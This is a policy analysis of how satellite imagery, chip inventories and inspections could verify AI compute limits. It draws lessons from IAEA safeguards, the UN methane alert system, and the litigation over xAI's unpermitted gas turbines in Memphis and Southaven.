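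*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simpler system that relies on site visits. Countries would report where their AI data centers are, count the chips in each and keep a registry. Inspectors would check in person that a random sample of the registered chips was present, and cameras could watch for chips leaving between visits. According to the paper, satellite images of construction would be a highly feasible addition, available within a year.

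A small sample can be surprisingly informative. Suppose a company declares 67,000 chips but has secretly moved 5% of them, or about 3,350. If an inspector picks 60 chips at random from the registry and asks to see them, the chance of finding at least one missing is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{60}\approx 95\%$$

This works only if each chip has an identifier that the company can't copy. A satellite image wouldn't show that the chips were missing, because the building and its cooling equipment would look the same without them.

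### Images in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the best precedent for using images this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material or technology to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how IAEA analysts compare what a country reports, what inspectors find on site, and other material such as news, scientific papers and trade data. They reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

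Much of this work starts with an inventory. A nuclear facility must report the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material. The IAEA compares the report with data from its own inspections to see whether anything is missing. Krawec suggests a similar confidential inventory for data centers, listing the chips, other computer hardware and cooling systems.

The IAEA has a team that analyzes satellite images, which the Federation of American Scientists treats as evidence that images are effective. The team's existence suggests that the IAEA finds images useful alongside declarations and inspections, but not that images would work without them. For example, inspectors have to go inside a storage building to measure how much plutonium it holds, because no image can show that.

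IAEA inspectors also compare nuclear facilities with their declared designs, partly through visits during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes the same for data centers, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Satellite images taken before the roof goes on could help inspectors decide when to visit and which parts of the plan to question.

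Suitable documents may already exist. Data Centre Magazine's *The First Tier-Certified AI Data Centre in MENA* reports that Uptime Institute has certified the design documents for Khazna's Ajman site. The certificate covers only the plans, so it doesn't establish that the finished building matches them or that the site is operating. An inspector with the plans could compare them with the foundations in the images and later with the finished rooms.

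The precedent has two weaknesses. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so even a mature system of declarations and inspections needs outside information about what countries don't declare. Inspectors would also learn less from checking a chip inventory than a nuclear one. Diverting or further enriching nuclear material changes the inventory they check, but a developer can carry out a forbidden training run without moving any chips from their declared locations.

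### What the check requires

Khazna chose what to announce and how to word it. For a reliable check, the owner must be required to declare specific facts in defined terms. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages, from site clearing through foundations, steel framing and roofing to commissioning. A rule could require a report when the frame covers the whole floor area, and an analyst could check that report with one clear image. Commissioning happens mostly indoors, so checking it would need another kind of evidence. Sometimes an existing permit can serve as the declaration, as with the gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site.

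Krawec rates the feasibility of mandatory hardware inventories as low for now, because they would need a central body with the power to compel companies to report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an arrangement that could start with existing governments. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would check that they had done so before giving them access to the chips. These notifications would declare the training run itself, which lists of buildings don't include. The board considers the system technically feasible but warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification.

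A treaty would need a list of data centers that governments had submitted and accepted as binding. The public list compiled by Epoch AI covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and no owner has a duty to correct it. Governments might resist disclosing locations, but the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The location of a data center is also less sensitive than the models and code inside it.

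The parties would also have to decide which buildings belong on the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a rule requiring countries to list every data center above 5 megawatts would include government sites with classified networks. Listing only sites with AI chips would leave out many of these, but then an image couldn't show whether an unlisted data center belonged on the list. In 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI, so most unlisted sites would probably have been left off legitimately.

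Data centers can also be small enough to be hard to spot. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 US homes, and one training run could be split across several such clusters. The paper therefore proposes chip accounting as the main check on whether the list is complete, supplemented by monitoring data center construction. It suggests that focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are less able than governments to hide a site.

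After the April 2025 announcement, an outside analyst had no right to make Khazna explain which steel structures it meant, or to visit the site in Ajman. The next image in the Federation's series came five weeks later. Inspectors working under an agreement could ask for an explanation at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with such a request when a finding is ambiguous, then moving to a focused investigation and, if doubts remain, to more intrusive checks at that site.

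Inspectors would need the same right when an image does contradict a declaration. Two extra buildings might hold undeclared chips or might be warehouses, and only a visit would show which. An owner hiding chips would have reason to refuse one. The paper suggests that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so that inspectors could report a breach without proving what was in the buildings.

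## Compelled response: what must follow a finding

The seventh premise is that a finding leads to correction. Methane provides a test of this, because the UN's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) has sent out satellite findings since 2023 and tracks what happens next. Most of its alerts have gone unanswered, and only a small share of the sources are known to have stopped emitting. The United States and the European Union have written rules that would require operators to act, but both are now delaying or weakening them. None of the main AI laws requires a developer to respond when an outsider finds a large cluster, although the EU's AI Act comes fairly close.

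Several things can follow a detection, and news reports often confuse them. A notification passes the finding to an operator or a government. A reply explains the cause, and a repair ends the release. Legal compulsion means that the operator has to reply or repair whether it wants to or not. A compelled response needs five parts:

- a rule that forbids or requires something
- a trigger, meaning the kind of finding that starts a duty to act
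- an addressee who has that duty
- a remedy that the addressee must carry out
- a sanction if the addressee does nothing

### From a satellite image to an alert

MARS draws on more than 30 satellite instruments. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) describes how AI models flag likely plumes in the images and analysts at the UN's International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO) check each one before notifying anyone. The models flagged 80–85% of the detections that the analysts later confirmed. With this help, the analysts can process 12 to 15 times more data, and the system has examined over 1.3 million satellite observations since 2023.

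IMEO aims to notify the government and the company within 15 days of the observation. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *UNEP, partners ramp up efforts to address major methane leaks* says that countries and operators are "encouraged to investigate, share information, and act". MARS has no rule, remedy or sanction of its own to compel a response. It can apply some pressure, because IMEO publishes which notifications received an answer and which led to successful action.

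A government can supply the missing parts. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* proposes a procedure with deadlines of 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the size of the release and whether it recurs. In the most urgent cases, an official has 24 hours to classify the alert and another 24 to contact the likely operator. The operator then has ten days to find the source and either fix it or plan a fix. The official has ten more days to verify the operator's response and eight to record the event and report back to IMEO.

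These deadlines aren't binding, and the IEA calls them ambitious. It advises governments to give officials clear legal authority to require answers and repairs, which would bring the procedure close to a compelled response.

### Replies and repairs

The response rate rose from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025, and Bloomberg Philanthropies reported 13% in June 2026. A response only means that someone has investigated and sent information back, although Global Issues described the 12% as alerts "leading to action". An operator's reply that the release was permitted and will happen again counts as a response.

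The rate also counts sources, although most reports describe it as a share of alerts. According to New Energy World, IMEO calculates it over twelve months by dividing the number of sources for which it has received a response by the number for which it has issued an alert. A source with twenty alerts in that period therefore counts once.

The global figure hides large differences between countries. Baker (2026) reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that MARS alerted the United States to 350 sources in 2025, more than any other country, and that its response rate was the lowest, at 2%. That is about seven sources. Turkmenistan responded for 21% of its sources, and Argentina, Mexico and Brazil for all of theirs. By June 2026, ten countries had reached 80%, the rate the UN wants worldwide by 2030.

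Repairs are much rarer. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026), in *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System*, give the MARS team's own figures for oil and gas:

| Outcome | Sources | Share of sources notified |
|---|---|---|
| IMEO sent a notification | More than 1,500 | 100% |
| A company or government explained the cause and current status | More than 170 | About 11% |
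| Effective mitigation | Nearly 25 | Under 2% |

Later counts are higher. Baker reports that 41 sources in 11 countries had stopped emitting, six of them in 2026. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) gives the newest total, 46 sources in 13 countries, from the COP31 climate conference in November. Even this total is at most about 3% of the sources notified.

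The counts don't quite match. If six of the 41 sources stopped in 2026, then about 35 had stopped by the end of 2025, well above the "nearly 25" in the table. The lower figure may be slightly older, or the MARS team may have used a stricter standard, since it excludes temporary fixes.

Some of the 46 are clear successes. In Algeria, a MARS alert led to the repair of a leak that had gone on for decades. In other cases the alert's effect is less clear. The largest source that stopped in early 2026 was a flare in Iraq, apparently in the Zubair field. The flare went out of use when the operators sent the gas to a newer facility, but they might have done so even without an alert. The lead operator, Eni, did not confirm that it had closed that source.

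The UN's environment program compares the 46 repairs to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. This comparison seems to describe the methane the sources released before they stopped, because the figures for the first 41 sources and for the five newest both work out at one car for every 50 kilograms emitted. How much methane the repairs prevented depends on how long the releases would otherwise have continued. The first 41 sources had emitted about 1.2 million tonnes since early 2023. Averaged per year, that is roughly 0.3% of the IEA's estimate of annual emissions from oil, gas and coal.

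Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues partly defend the low repair count. According to the feedback they have received, most of the plumes came from short, permitted events, such as planned work and emergency releases, which may leave nothing to repair. Other operators have applied only temporary fixes, or have begun work that will take months or years. This is plausible and agrees with California's finding that many plumes had lawful causes. But the evidence comes from the 11% of sources for which someone replied, and operators with a lawful explanation have more reason to reply than those with a neglected leak.

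For its first three years, MARS also limited its alerts to oil and gas. Baker reports that 33 of the world's 50 largest sources were linked to coal or waste. The largest was probably a landfill in Chile. The satellites had detected many coal and waste sources, but the UN did not start notifying anyone about them until 2026.

Steinhardt's claim that major leaks are "now repaired within days of detection" doesn't describe the typical case. MARS can take up to 15 days to send its notification, and the IEA's fastest schedule allows the operator another 12 days to fix the leak or produce a plan. Most sources are not known to have been repaired at all. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that satellites have made quick repair possible where a government or company already wants it.

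### What methane rules require

The US Super Emitter Program has all five parts of a compelled response. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Methane Super Emitter Program* explains that certified third parties that use approved technology to measure a release of at least 100 kilograms an hour may report it within 15 days of detection. If the report passes EPA's check, the agency sends it to the site's owner or operator, who must begin an investigation within five days and report the result within 15.

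According to Harvard EELP's *Super Emitter Program*, the EPA uses one section of the Clean Air Act to require the investigation and another to require a repair if the cause was equipment failure rather than normal operation. The program also gives companies a reason to report on time. The EPA at first publishes each release without naming a company, but if the company misses the deadline for its report, the agency intends to publish the name it reasonably believes to be correct.

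None of this is in operation. The EPA has postponed the program until 22 January 2027, and on 27 October 2026 it proposed abolishing the program altogether. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites legal concerns, questions whether the program is necessary, and says that operators already get timely information in other ways. President Trump announced the same day that he was "officially terminating" the methane rules, but the proposal must still go through a comment period of at least 48 days.

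The European Union has relied more on its power as a buyer. *Improving the Control of Methane Emissions Using Satellite Data* (Parson, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan that requires importers to submit emissions data for each source and follow procedures for finding and repairing leaks. Under the EU's 2024 methane regulation, national authorities must also investigate substantiated complaints from outsiders about possible breaches by operators. For a very large release outside the EU, the European Commission mostly has to rely on talks with the country concerned.

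These rules are losing force too. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed a one-year delay to the monitoring and reporting rules and allowed countries to suspend penalties. The European Parliament then voted for a three-year delay. Supporters of delay cite energy prices and the war in Iran, although the Commission itself has said the rules pose no risk to affordability or supply.

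Better satellites have not prevented any of this. On 10 October 2026, Carbon Mapper's Tanager-1 detected methane leaks in the Texas Permian Basin, and two days later the newly launched Tanager-2 confirmed the plume. Later that month, Trump announced the rollback in the same state. "It's not a visibility challenge anymore," said Riley Duren, Carbon Mapper's chief executive. Colman and colleagues call California's system the only one in the country that uses satellites to enforce methane rules.

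### Whether AI laws provide a trigger

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases of theft or deception by a model, but not a large training run by itself.

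Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Neither kind of report gives the state power to stop a training run.

If a company trained a model above SB 53's threshold and ignored the law, an outsider's finding about compute might still help California's attorney general show that the law applied to it. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation. But the attorney general would need evidence of the training run's size, and the size of a building gives only an upper limit, so a satellite finding could justify an inquiry but would rarely prove the case.

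New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The deadline is shorter than California's, but a safety incident again triggers the duty to report. A developer might have to report an incident it learned about from an outsider, but an outsider's message that its data center had 100 megawatts of IT power would not create that duty.

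Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The other two state laws have no such requirement. Colorado has a similar rule for methane, under which an independent auditor must certify oil and gas producers' emissions inventories. But the Illinois audit is due every year whatever outsiders find, so it isn't a response to a finding.

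The European Union's AI Act is the closest match. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP, or of learning that it will. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold, or that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. After an alert, the Commission may request documents, evaluate the model and require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever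 is higher.

An outsider's finding about compute could therefore lead to a compelled response in the EU, but only if the outsider persuades the panel to send an alert and the Commission then chooses to use its powers. The alert must include its reasons and a point of contact for the provider, so an analyst who has found a building but doesn't know who operates it can't supply enough for one. The Act also regulates models that providers place on the EU market, so it might not cover a company that trained a model in another country and used it only internally there.

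Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, a stronger remedy than the state laws provide. The regulator would learn about models mainly from evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A satellite finding might prompt such a regulator to ask questions, but it wouldn't trigger the powers Transformer describes.

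### A duty to answer for an undeclared cluster

Lawmakers could write a compute rule that works more like the Super Emitter Program. The last column below is a hypothetical example based on the capacity rules discussed earlier.

| Part | US Super Emitter Program, as written | EU AI Act after a panel alert | Possible rule on undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Standards for oil and gas equipment | Duties for models with systemic risk | Owners must declare AI clusters above a set capacity |
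| Trigger | A certified third party measures at least 100 kg an hour | The panel suspects systemic risk, and the Commission decides to act | A certified third party finds an unlisted site with cooling for at least 10 MW |
| Addressee | The site's owner or operator | The model's provider | The site's operator, who must name the chip owner and tenants |
| Remedy | Investigate, report and, for covered faults, repair | Supply information, reduce the risk or withdraw the model | Explain the site's use and, if doubts remain, admit an inspector |
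| Sanction | Clean Air Act penalties and public naming | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines, or loss of power or chip supplies |

The most useful feature of the US program is that a satellite measurement can trigger an investigation without proving a violation. The satellite measures 100 kilograms of methane an hour, and the operator then investigates whether equipment has failed. A rule on undeclared clusters could likewise require the operator or an inspector to establish whether an unlisted building contains AI chips.

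Many findings would concern innocent sites, but the burden on those sites could be modest if a letter and a few documents were usually enough to clear them. The number of letters also seems manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of at most 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is fewer than the number of methane sources MARS has sent notifications about.

A rule that limits the size of training runs is much harder to enforce this way, partly because of timing. Suppose an outsider takes 15 days to report a run, as MARS aims to do, and officials and the developer then take 30 days to respond, as in the IEA's fastest procedure. A 90-day run would be half finished by then, and the chips at the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example could have done about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Under the IEA's regular 90-day procedure, the run would end before the response was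 complete.

Repairing a methane leak late still helps, because it prevents further emissions. Stopping a training run late leaves the developer with a partly trained model, because developers regularly save copies during training, and they could continue the run elsewhere. A remedy would therefore have to cover the saved copies as well as the chips, for example by requiring the developer to place those copies under an inspector's control. Officials have much more time if the rule applies to a site's computing capacity, because they can question the owner during the months or years of construction.

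### What it costs to comply

Parson and colleagues group the incentives to cut methane into economic, legal and reputational ones. The economic incentive often favors repair. A leak of 1,000 kilograms an hour loses about 8,800 tonnes of methane a year, worth about $1.4 million at an assumed gas price of $3 per million British thermal units. The operator can sell that gas if the leak can be repaired and the site has a pipeline.

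This helps explain why the German lawmaker Jutta Paulus argues that delaying the EU's rules makes gas scarcer. But selling the saved gas doesn't cover the cost of every repair. The IEA estimates that companies could avoid a little over a quarter of methane emissions from fossil fuels at no net cost, and small producers have long complained about the expense of avoiding the rest. Parson and colleagues also list reasons for inaction that have little to do with money, including a lack of staff, authority or trust in the data.

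An AI developer has the opposite economic incentive. The 67,000 H100s at the 100-megawatt site would cost about $3.2 million a day to rent, assuming $2 an hour each. If an official stopped the training run, the developer could offset part of that by using some of the chips to serve users. It would lose more from the delay to its next model while competitors continued, and it would recover no saleable product to make up for that loss.

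A sanction has to outweigh this loss, after allowing for the chance that it never comes. In a simple model, a developer that cares only about money will comply if

$$p \times q \times S > G$$

where $G$ is what it gains from breaking the rule, $S$ is the size of the sanction, $p$ is the probability that someone finds the violation, and $q$ is the probability that the finding leads to the sanction. If a forbidden run is worth $500 million to the developer, outsiders find 90% of such runs and half of the findings lead to a sanction, then $S$ has to exceed about $1.1 billion.

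California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about seven and a half hours of chip rental at this site. A fine of 3% on a company with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion, which would be enough in this example. However, neither law bans a run because of its size, so for now these penalties deter failures to publish, notify or report. Better satellites may achieve little by themselves, because if $q$ is close to zero in the model, as it is when no law applies, raising $p$ from 50% to 99% hardly changes the developer's decision.

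### Publicity and investors

Law might matter less if publicity and investors could also get companies and governments to respond. The methane figures partly support this. The response rate to MARS rose from 1% to 12% without any binding international duty to respond, and ten countries have reached 80%. Direct letters to companies may work even better. In 2026, Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices to companies with super-emitting sites in 13 US states, and Duren says about half of the recipients responded.

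That is far above the 2% that MARS achieved in the United States in 2025, although the two figures cover different years and measure different things. Publicity doesn't fully explain the Carbon Mapper result. Duren attributes the missing responses partly to differences in state incentives and penalties, a lack of staff and the absence of a national policy.

Publicity has done much less to bring about repairs. IMEO names the countries that don't respond, and the repairs would often pay for themselves, yet only about 3% of the notified sources are known to have stopped emitting. The United States had the lowest response rate, despite its free press and many publicly traded oil companies. Antoine Halff, who co-founded the methane-tracking company Kayrros, told Politico that some companies had resisted what they saw as naming and shaming. He also said that the push to certify gas as responsibly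 produced seemed to be fading amid worries about energy security.

AI developers may be more sensitive to publicity than oil companies. Only a few are at the frontier, they sell to the public, and they compete for employees who can leave. A credible report that one of them had broken a promise would probably get more attention than a plume over one of 1,500 wells and pipelines, and could well lead the company to explain itself publicly. Abandoning a valuable training run is much more to ask of a company, and the small number of methane repairs is a reason to doubt that publicity alone would make it do so.

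For publicity to work, there must also be something to criticize. A methane plume looks like waste even when it is lawful, and shareholders can gain when the company stops it. Companies advertise their large AI clusters, as OpenAI did when it announced where it had trained GPT-5.5, and the investors who paid for the chips want them in use. Critics have a stronger case when a data center appears to break an ordinary rule that already specifies who must comply and what the penalty is, which is why the dispute over xAI's Memphis site centered on permits for gas turbines.

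## The gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center

In spring 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. A satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists treats this as evidence that images can help hold companies to their legal commitments. It says xAI had been offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines, began dismantling the extra ones after public complaints, and was within its limit by October.

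The account gives the correct turbine counts but gets the permit history wrong. It also omits that by the end of August xAI had installed 18 more turbines without a permit in Southaven, Mississippi, a few miles away. A lawsuit over that site is still in court.

### The count in Memphis

Most of the public record comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local groups and the civil rights organization NAACP against xAI. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, residents were the first to notice the turbines, in summer 2024. On 1 August SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits for the site, and the department found none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received it on 2 July.

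When the airplane flew over, xAI had no permit for any of the 35 turbines, and its pending application covered 15. SELC is a party to the dispute, but Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines*, a trade press report from the time, also compares the 35 with the number in xAI's application.

The photographs therefore established the number of turbines but didn't discover them. After Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 were in use, SELC commissioned thermal images from a second flight, which showed more than 30 operating. This is the most impressive use of images in the case, because it refuted a specific public claim within weeks. A thermal satellite with 3.5-meter pixels could perhaps have done the same, since turbines of the type in the county's permit are about 30 meters long.

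It is less clear why xAI removed the turbines. On 17 June 2025 SELC sent xAI formal notice that the NAACP intended to sue, and SELC says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after that letter. But the NAACP's announcement of the letter mentions new satellite images in which some turbines were already gone. Grid power is another possible reason. The local utility said in May that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and would probably receive another 150 in the fall. If the turbines were a stopgap, xAI would soon have needed fewer of them anyway.

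### Whether temporary turbines need permits

According to SELC, the county health department, the mayor and the Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce all held that a company could run turbines without a permit as long as they were "temporary". SELC appealed to the local air pollution board, which held a seven-hour hearing in December 2025. Several members had serious concerns about the department's decisions, but the board dismissed the appeals as moot, so it never decided whether the Memphis turbines had needed permits.

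xAI made a similar argument in Mississippi. The law firm Greenberg Traurig summarizes it as a claim that turbines on trailers are temporary mobile units, exempt from the rules for stationary sources. xAI could also point to a regulator who agreed. On 25 July 2025 it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans for Southaven. Four days later the department replied that the turbines were exempt, because they would stay on flatbed trailers and remain on the site for less than 12 months.

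The EPA took a different position in January 2026, when it revised its standards for gas turbines. NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the agency saying it has historically regulated turbines, "even those that may be portable", as stationary sources. SELC takes the revision to mean that even temporary turbines need permits. The passages in the brief concern portability rather than time on site, so they address the "mobile" argument more directly than the "temporary" one.

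The NAACP answers the second argument by saying that the Clean Air Act doesn't exempt temporary major sources, and that these turbines aren't temporary anyway. They stand on concrete pads, with gas and water lines, 17 transformers and power lines to the data center. One turbine model weighs more than 200,000 pounds.

### Across the state line in Southaven

The Southaven turbines power Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center, about a mile away. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought the site, a former power plant, in July 2025. The state knew of the plan that month, but SELC says the first public sign of unpermitted turbines came in November, when neighbors complained about the noise. Anyone checking only the Memphis site in October would have seen xAI complying with its permit.

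The NAACP's brief gives the counts up to April 2026. The June figures come from Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), which cites a local news report on court filings, and from Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*. Earthjustice is a law group that, with SELC, represents the NAACP.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Evidence |
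|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | Project updates |
| December 2025 | 27 | Project updates |
| 3 March 2026 | 27 | Satellite photograph |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | Satellite photograph |
| June 2026 | 57 or 59 | Court filings; the NAACP's lawyers |

The NAACP sent xAI notice of a second lawsuit on 13 February 2026, and xAI added six turbines in Southaven during the 60-day notice period. xAI had removed turbines in Memphis after a similar NAACP letter. The different outcomes are a reason to doubt that the Memphis letter and photographs were enough by themselves to bring about the removal.

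In March, Mississippi gave MZX Tech a permit for 41 turbines, but the NAACP says the permit covers a different set of turbines with better pollution controls. The NAACP sued in April and asked in May for an order to stop the existing turbines while the case continued.

In June the US Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit and dismiss it. It argued mainly about who may enforce the Clean Air Act, not about whether the turbines were mobile. According to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the suit but could not end it by itself. Four days later the government filed a complaint asking her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection.

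On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules. This finding removes one of xAI's main defenses for now. Brown has not decided whether xAI violated the Act. In October the NAACP's lawyers still described the plant as operating.

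### The five parts of a compelled response

The Clean Air Act supplies all five parts: a rule, a trigger, an addressee, a remedy and a sanction. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) shows how they apply in Southaven.

| Part | Under the Clean Air Act | Memphis | Southaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A new major source needs a permit before construction | County treated temporary turbines as exempt | State treated the turbines as exempt; a judge has rejected the "mobile" argument |
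| Trigger | Affected citizens can give 60 days' notice and then sue | Notice in June 2025 | Notice in February 2026, lawsuit in April |
| Addressee | The owner and the operator | xAI | xAI and MZX Tech |
| Remedy | Stop until permitted, and install pollution controls | xAI removed turbines and got a permit for 15 | Requested |
| Sanction | Civil penalties for each day of violation | None in SELC's timeline | Requested |

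Identifying the addressee was the easiest part. MZX Tech is named on the deed, and xAI's officers wrote to the regulator. Because the Act covers owners as well as operators, the companies had little to gain from arguing over which of them was "the operator", unlike at Abilene.

Aerial photographs of the turbines did not oblige any official to act, whereas a certified measurement under the US methane program would oblige the operator to investigate. In August 2024, before it had any photographs, SELC asked the county to investigate, and by the following spring the county still hadn't required the company to stop. The photographs could support a lawsuit, but only because Congress had given private citizens the right to bring one.

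That right matters most when regulators side with the company, as they did in both states. Greenberg Traurig wrote in August that a ruling for the NAACP would confirm that a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily prevent private enforcement. The October rulings support that view, although a higher court could still disagree. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties against AI developers. If the attorney general declined to act, an outsider with good photographic evidence would be in a worse position than the NAACP.

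### Why counting turbines was enough

A plant counts as a major source under the permit rule if it has the potential to emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, so the NAACP doesn't have to measure actual emissions. An engineer working for the NAACP estimated that 27 turbines could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 64 tons each on average. Four average turbines would pass the threshold, so an analyst who miscounted the turbines by ten would still have correctly concluded that the plant was a major source.

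But the number of turbines is a poor guide to actual pollution. By the NAACP's figures, the 33 turbines on site in April could emit about 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while the fleet covered by the new permit would emit almost 425 tons. It has more turbines, but the permit requires pollution controls. The 12 turbines visible in Memphis in October 2025 therefore show that xAI was within the permitted number, but not that it was meeting the permit's emission limits.

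Pollution measurements played a smaller part than photographs. SELC cites a magazine report on a study that used NASA data and found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. It would be hard to trace a change that small to one company's turbines in a city with traffic and other industry. The photographs were more useful because they showed equipment on a known site, and lawyers could compare that equipment with permit records.

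This supports the earlier case for rules on computing capacity, because a turbine's potential to emit, like a chip's computing capacity, depends on the equipment and not on how much the owner uses it. But turbines are easier to check than chips, because they stand outdoors and manufacturers publish emissions data for them.

### What the turbines reveal about training

If the 27 turbines were the data center's only power supply, their 495 megawatts could support about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days, after overhead and under the same assumptions as the earlier 100-megawatt example. This figure doesn't show how much of the computation, if any, would go to a single training run.

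The information in court about how the chips are used came from xAI and the government. The Justice Department said that the data center trains and develops AI models critical to the economy and the military, according to *Justice department urges judge to throw out suit brought by NAACP*. xAI told the court that without the Southaven turbines its chatbot Grok "would largely cease to function", as Benzinga (2026) reports, and later said that the US military uses Grok for targeting. So the site appears to do both training and inference. xAI and the government had a reason to disclose this, since it supported their case for keeping the power on. A developer accused of an illegal training run would have a reason to hide how it used its chips.

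Whether xAI broke the law doesn't depend on any of these statements. The permit question would be the same if Colossus 2 were a bitcoin mine or a steelworks, and the NAACP's lawyers never had to find out how large a model xAI was training. A court order to turn off the turbines would still help after a long delay, but a limit on training would have to be enforced much sooner. The first 18 turbines had been powering Colossus 2 for almost a year when Brown issued her October rulings, long enough for three consecutive 90-day training runs.
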